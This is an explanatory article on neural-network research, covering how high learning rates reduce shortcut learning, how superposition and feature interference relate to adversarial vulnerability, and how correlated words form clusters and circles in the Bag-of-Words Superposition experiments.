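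Many of the tests used images with a deliberate shortcut. In Colored MNIST, a digit's colour indicates its identity in 97.5% of training examples but is useless at test time. Double MNIST puts two digits side by side, and the brighter one is the misleading cue. MNIST-CIFAR pairs an easy digit with a harder picture of an object. In most experiments, the team kept the learning rate constant, used no explicit regularisation and stopped once training accuracy reached 100%. The ranges below are the lowest and highest averages across the learning rates tried, and both measures generally rose with the learning rate.

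| Dataset and network | Test accuracy | Prunability |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, simple fully connected network | 72.7% to 76.1% | 0.94 to 0.97 |
| Colored MNIST, ResNet18 | 68.3% to 91.5% | 0.25 to 0.77 |
| Double MNIST, ResNet50 | 42.0% to 95.7% | 0.23 to 0.50 |
| MNIST-CIFAR, simple fully connected network | 35.2% to 35.4% | 0.93 to 0.94 |
| MNIST-CIFAR, ResNet18 | 26.2% to 47.5% | 0.31 to 0.74 |
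| CelebA photographs, Swin Transformer | 40.9% to 48.2% | 0.34 to 0.61 |

(The CelebA accuracy is for the group of people on whom the network did worst.) The gains can be very large in large networks but negligible in simple ones. A researcher who tests a new method for avoiding shortcuts against a baseline with a low learning rate could therefore badly overstate the method's benefit.

The evidence that learning rate is special is weaker, because several alternatives matched or beat it on either accuracy or prunability, though none did as well on both across all the datasets. On Colored MNIST with ResNet18, tuning the learning rate gave at best 92.2% accuracy and a prunability of 0.80. Tuning momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, gave 91.2% and 0.75, and a penalty on the absolute size of the weights gave 90.3% and 0.86. Combining a high learning rate with a penalty on squared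 weights gave better results than any of these, at 94.3% and 0.87.

The proposed mechanism again involves growing logits. A network learns the easy cue first, so it gets the typical examples right and the exceptions wrong. Large steps make its logits grow quickly, and it becomes very confident in both its right and wrong predictions. Cross-entropy assigns a high loss to confident mistakes.

Suppose there are two classes, and a shortcut gives the wrong answer for one example in 40. If the network follows the shortcut and always gives its preferred answer a logit 2 higher than the other, each typical example has a loss of about 0.13 and the exception has a loss of 2.13, which is 30% of the total. If all the logits are multiplied by 5, the typical losses fall almost to zero while the exception's rises to 10, more than 99.9% of the total, so training concentrates on the exception. In general,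 when the logits grow by a factor k, the ratio of the exception's loss to a typical example's grows like k·e^(αk), where α is the original lead on the typical examples.

Naïve loss minimisation involves the same scaling but has nearly the opposite effect. It starts only once the network makes no mistakes on the training data, so there are none for the scaling to magnify.

In ResNet18, exceptions' peak share of the loss during training correlated strongly with final test accuracy. Consistent with this, about 1,000 steps at a high learning rate gave almost all the benefit on CIFAR10, even if the rate then fell. Aahlad Puli and colleagues offered a competing explanation, that large learning rates help by evening out the losses on typical and exceptional examples. Barsbey and colleagues found that the average losses were closer together at low rates, slightly so on Colored MNIST and by a factor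 of more than 1,000 on Double MNIST.

The team also argues that hidden shortcuts explain part of the known advantage of large learning rates on ordinary image tasks. On CIFAR10 and CIFAR100, networks trained at high rates relied less on the background, according to a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. The pattern was similar on ImageNet. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because these datasets don't label which cues are misleading, and relying less on the background could accompany better accuracy without causing it.

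## Work on how networks store overlapping features, 2025 and 2026

Prieto has also studied how trained networks store what they have learned. He is second author of a 2025 paper on why tiny changes to an input can fool a network, and first author of *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. Both papers start from the idea that networks represent many more features than they have room to store separately.

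### Features, superposition and interference

A layer's activity is a list of numbers, one for each unit, so researchers treat it as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that the network represents, usually as a direction in that space. A layer with 500 units has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. If it represents more features than that, some of the directions must overlap, which is called superposition. Superposition causes interference, meaning that a reading of one feature also picks up part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

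Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate superposition with three colours in two dimensions. Red, green and blue point in directions 120 degrees apart. If only red is present, at strength 1, the readout is 1 for red and −0.5 for each of the others. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which recovers the input exactly. If red and green are both present, each comes back at half strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel and the result is the same as for no colour. So the scheme works well only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

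Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic set out this picture in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it. The networks arranged the feature directions in regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons, or in opposite pairs. In this account, interference is noise that a good arrangement keeps small. The ReLU removes what is left, with help from a negative bias that cancels small positive errors but also slightly weakens the true signal.

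Most of those experiments used features that occur independently. Elhage and colleagues knew that real features don't, and they noticed that correlated features sometimes merged, which they took as a hint of "PCA-like behavior". Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises data by the few directions in which it varies most. Prieto's 2026 paper follows up on their observation.

### Interference and adversarial examples

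An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it but a person would not. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, argue that superposition can make networks vulnerable to such inputs. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, so interference stays manageable. An altered input can activate features in combinations that never occur naturally, and their interference can add up to a wrong answer.

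Edward Stevinson, the lead author, is a PhD student in the CIRCLE group under Birdal and works on interpretability and adversarial robustness, according to his profile at Imperial College London. He previously worked as a software engineer and research scientist at companies including IBM. He is also second author of the feature-geometry paper. The team released the adversarial paper in October 2025 as *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, and it appeared at ICML 2026 under its new title.

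Their main test is an artificial task. The network receives evidence for several classes and has to name the class with the most, but its middle layer has fewer dimensions than there are classes. The right answer is known even when the input is altered. The team used the overlaps in the middle layer to predict which alteration would be most effective. Their predictions closely matched the alterations found by a standard attack method, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as classes, none of the 1,000 attacks tried at each strength succeeded.

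The same account explains why an attack designed for one network often works on another. Correlations in the training data restrict how features can be arranged, so networks trained on strongly correlated data end up with nearly the same overlaps. Between such networks, 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 33% when features were correlated only in pairs and 5% when they were independent.

The team then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. An attack that made one classifier mistake a truck for a car also suppressed "horse" and boosted "ship", as expected from the overlaps. On CIFAR10, the correlation between predicted and actual effects on the other classes was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes and 0.16 when it had ten. Without a narrow layer, stronger weight decay raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79 because it made the network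 use fewer dimensions.

These correlations measure how closely attacks follow the overlaps, not how easily the attacks succeed, so the image results are weaker evidence about the cause than the results from the artificial task. Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not necessary. Liv Gorton and Owen Lewis made a related argument two months earlier in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025).

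### Constructive interference

The adversarial paper treats interference as harmful, but Prieto and colleagues argued in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, presented at ICLR 2026, that it can also help. They started from other researchers' findings that language models have clusters of related features and arrange the months of the year in a circle. These findings did not match the 2022 picture, because if networks keep overlaps small, related words should not point in similar directions.

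Suppose two words always occur together, and a network has one dimension to store them in. It can give each word a weight of 1/√2, or about 0.71. When both are present, the input is (1, 1) and the stored number is 0.71 + 0.71, or about 1.41. To read a word back, the network multiplies the stored number by the same weight, which gives exactly 1 for each word. Half of each value comes from the other word. If only the first word were present, the input would be (1, 0), the stored number would be 0.71 and the output would be (0.5, 0.5). That output is wrong, but it doesn't add to the network's error because the words never occur apart.

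Under the 2022 picture, the weights would be 1 and −1. With these weights, (1, 0) becomes (1, −1), which the ReLU corrects to (1, 0). But (1, 1) is stored as 0 and reconstructed as (0, 0). This arrangement therefore works well for words that rarely appear together, but not for words that always do.

In general, the network rebuilds feature i as

ReLU( ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ + bᵢ ),

where fᵢ is the feature's value, wᵢ its direction and bᵢ its bias. The sum over all other features j is the interference, and ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ measures how far two directions overlap. Without the ReLU, the best possible arrangement is the one PCA finds. If the data varies in no more directions than the network has dimensions, the interference on each feature then equals (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ. It is a fixed share of the feature's own value, and it supplies exactly the part that is missing. Real text only roughly meets this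 condition, so some harmful interference remains for the ReLU to remove.

Prieto and colleagues define two kinds of superposition. They score each feature's reconstruction with R², which is 1 for perfect recovery and 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average. Features are in superposition if their directions overlap and some decoder still recovers each of them to within a chosen tolerance. A feature is in *linear superposition* if a linear decoder, which only takes weighted sums and adds a constant, can recover it. It is in *non-linear superposition* if recovery needs a non-linear decoder, such as one with a ReLU.

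A ReLU decoder can do much better than a linear one. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) worked out the case of two independent features with weights of 1 and −1. If each feature is present 1% of the time, a ReLU decoder reaches an R² of about 0.99, while the best linear decoder reaches 0.5 however rare the features are.

Weight decay favours the linear kind because it needs smaller weights. In the two-word example, the squared weights add up to 1 for the shared arrangement and 2 for the opposite one. More generally, storing d features and filtering out the interference requires squared weights that total about d, since each direction needs a length near 1. The PCA arrangement needs a total of only m, the number of dimensions. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the totals are roughly 10,000 and 1,000. The smaller weights are only worthwhile if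 the features are correlated enough for the PCA arrangement to rebuild them well.

In a small experiment, the arrangement of features depended on how many dimensions the network had. The team generated data with 12 features, correlated in a ring like the months, and trained networks with a ReLU to compress it. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle, as they did without the ReLU. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs. With 12, each feature had its own direction.

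### Bag-of-Words Superposition

To test the idea on real text, Prieto and colleagues needed naturally correlated features whose true values they knew. They used words as the features in a setting called Bag-of-Words Superposition (BOWS). They took the 10,000 most frequent words in the Wikipedia text of WikiText-103, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions. Each sample covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and records, with a 1 or a 0, whether each word occurs there. This gave 1,621,198 samples for training and 180,133 for validation. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, to store the 10,000 values in 200 to about 1,000 dimensions.

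With 200 dimensions, the words formed clusters by meaning, such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but came back when the team added weight decay, as expected from the argument about small weights. The evidence is mostly visual, from maps that flatten hundreds of dimensions into two, though two other ways of drawing the maps also produced clusters.

Words that the network reconstructed poorly, with an R² below 0.3, also clustered by meaning. A word can therefore appear near related words on such a map because the network has stored which words it usually occurs with, even when most of the information about the word itself is lost.

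The months formed a circle in a network with 1,000 dimensions. Applying PCA directly to the data gives the same circle, because January occurs with February and December more often than with August. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, so by the team's definition they are in linear superposition. "Christmas" lies near "December", which helps the network recover it. When all the months occur together, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel, so the network doesn't wrongly output "Christmas" for a page that lists every month.

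The clearest evidence that interference can help comes from how the network reconstructs the word "Beatles". The network barely reconstructs it when it is the only word in the input. In real passages its R² is above 0.5, and the surrounding words improve the reconstruction in 81% of the validation samples that contain it. If interference were only noise, the network would reconstruct the word best when it appeared alone. The ReLU is still needed because similar passages without "Beatles" would otherwise trigger it, so reconstructing one word can depend on both helpful interference and the ReLU.

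In a network with 800 dimensions and an R² threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition and 4,073 others were in non-linear superposition. Most of the remaining 5,405 presumably missed the threshold. These counts don't measure how much help words get from their neighbours. A common word with a direction almost to itself gets little help but still qualifies as being in linear superposition, because the definition requires only some overlap. The word "Beatles" gets a great deal of help but still relies on the ReLU.

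How a network stores a group of words also depends on how common the words are. As the team added dimensions, the months moved to separate directions fairly early, while the rarer Roman numerals kept their ordered pattern for longer. Larger samples of text, in which more words occur together, made the reconstructions more linear.

The clusters and circles also appeared with a different collection of web text, OpenWebText, and in a two-layer transformer. The transformer's task was to report which words had occurred so far in a passage, which is much closer to BOWS than to next-token prediction, which language models learn.

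### Presence-coding and value-coding features

Networks trained on modular addition also arrange the numbers in circles, which correlations can't explain because the training data pairs all the numbers evenly. Prieto and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of feature. A *presence-coding* feature records whether something is there, such as the word "cat". A *value-coding* feature records a quantity, such as a longitude or the cosine of an angle.

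If a network stores two such quantities, plotting them against each other can produce a shape even without superposition. For example, longitude and latitude give a map, and the sine and cosine of an angle give a circle. The circle is useful for modular addition because angles wrap around when added, like hours on a clock.

The team tested this on modular addition and on a task about the 1,000 most populous cities in the United States. For each pair of cities, a network had to choose which of eight compass directions led from one to the other, without being given any coordinates. The team fitted a linear readout of position on some of the cities, and it predicted the positions of the rest with an R² of 0.98. The network had therefore learned a map, presumably because subtracting coordinates is an easy way to find a direction.

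They then deleted parts of what the networks had stored about each city or number. The table shows test accuracy.

| Task | Nothing deleted | Only value-coding directions kept | Value-coding directions deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| City directions | 97.94% | 93.16% | 22.43% |
| Modular addition | 100% | 93.99% | 3.11% |

Keeping only the value-coding directions removed more than 90% of the dimensions and lowered performance by about five or six points. This is stronger evidence than the maps of word clusters because it shows that the networks use these directions to produce their answers.

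The distinction bears on the debate over the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions. Some researchers had taken the circle of months as a sign that certain concepts need more than one dimension. BOWS shows that a circle can arise from compressing twelve separate one-dimensional features, so the shape alone doesn't prove that they do. In a stricter version of the hypothesis, a larger value means more of the same thing. Value-coding features may be a real exception to this version, because doubling a stored cosine gives a different angle or no valid angle at all.

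Prieto and colleagues say BOWS is deliberately simple and doesn't capture the full richness of language models. Their autoencoder uses the same weights to store features and to read them, which real networks don't have to do. They have no complete mathematical account of when helpful interference predominates over filtering. They suggest using BOWS to test sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding features inside a network, because the right answers are known in BOWS.

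### Later uses

Shi and colleagues adopted the paper's notation and definitions for their September 2026 survey of the field because they wanted a definition based on directions rather than single neurons. Rotating two features that lie at right angles by 45 degrees makes every neuron respond to both, but the directions still don't overlap and no information is lost. Researchers have debated for years whether single neurons carry meaning on their own. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern language models have one main job, but inneratom-ai found in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026) that larger models need more neurons for each token.

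The survey also cautions that methods looking for a separate direction for each concept may count the merging of correlated features as a failure, even where it helps reconstruction. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues had independently drawn a similar distinction in *Spectral Superposition* (February 2026). They call interference "incidental" when unrelated features share space because they rarely occur together, and "structural" when the sharing reflects a real relation, such as the order of the days of the week.

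*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) defines "effective interference", a measure that depends on how often two features are active together as well as on how far their directions overlap. In the simplest case, it is the cosine similarity multiplied by the probability that both are active. Two features with a similarity of 0.5 that are both active in 1% of inputs would score 0.005. Two features with a similarity of 0.1 that are both active in half of inputs would score 0.05, which is higher even though their directions overlap less.

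In *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, Vompa (2026) objects that a network that reasons well may have to recognise unusual combinations, such as "Christmas in July", where the familiar context is missing. The BOWS results suggest that this is a real problem, since the autoencoder rebuilt "Christmas" at only 0.2 instead of 1 when given that word alone. Vompa proved that a linear decoder can usually read off a given set of active features if the number of dimensions grows roughly in proportion to the size of that set. But the proof assumes that the feature directions are random, so it doesn't cover arrangements like the circle of months.
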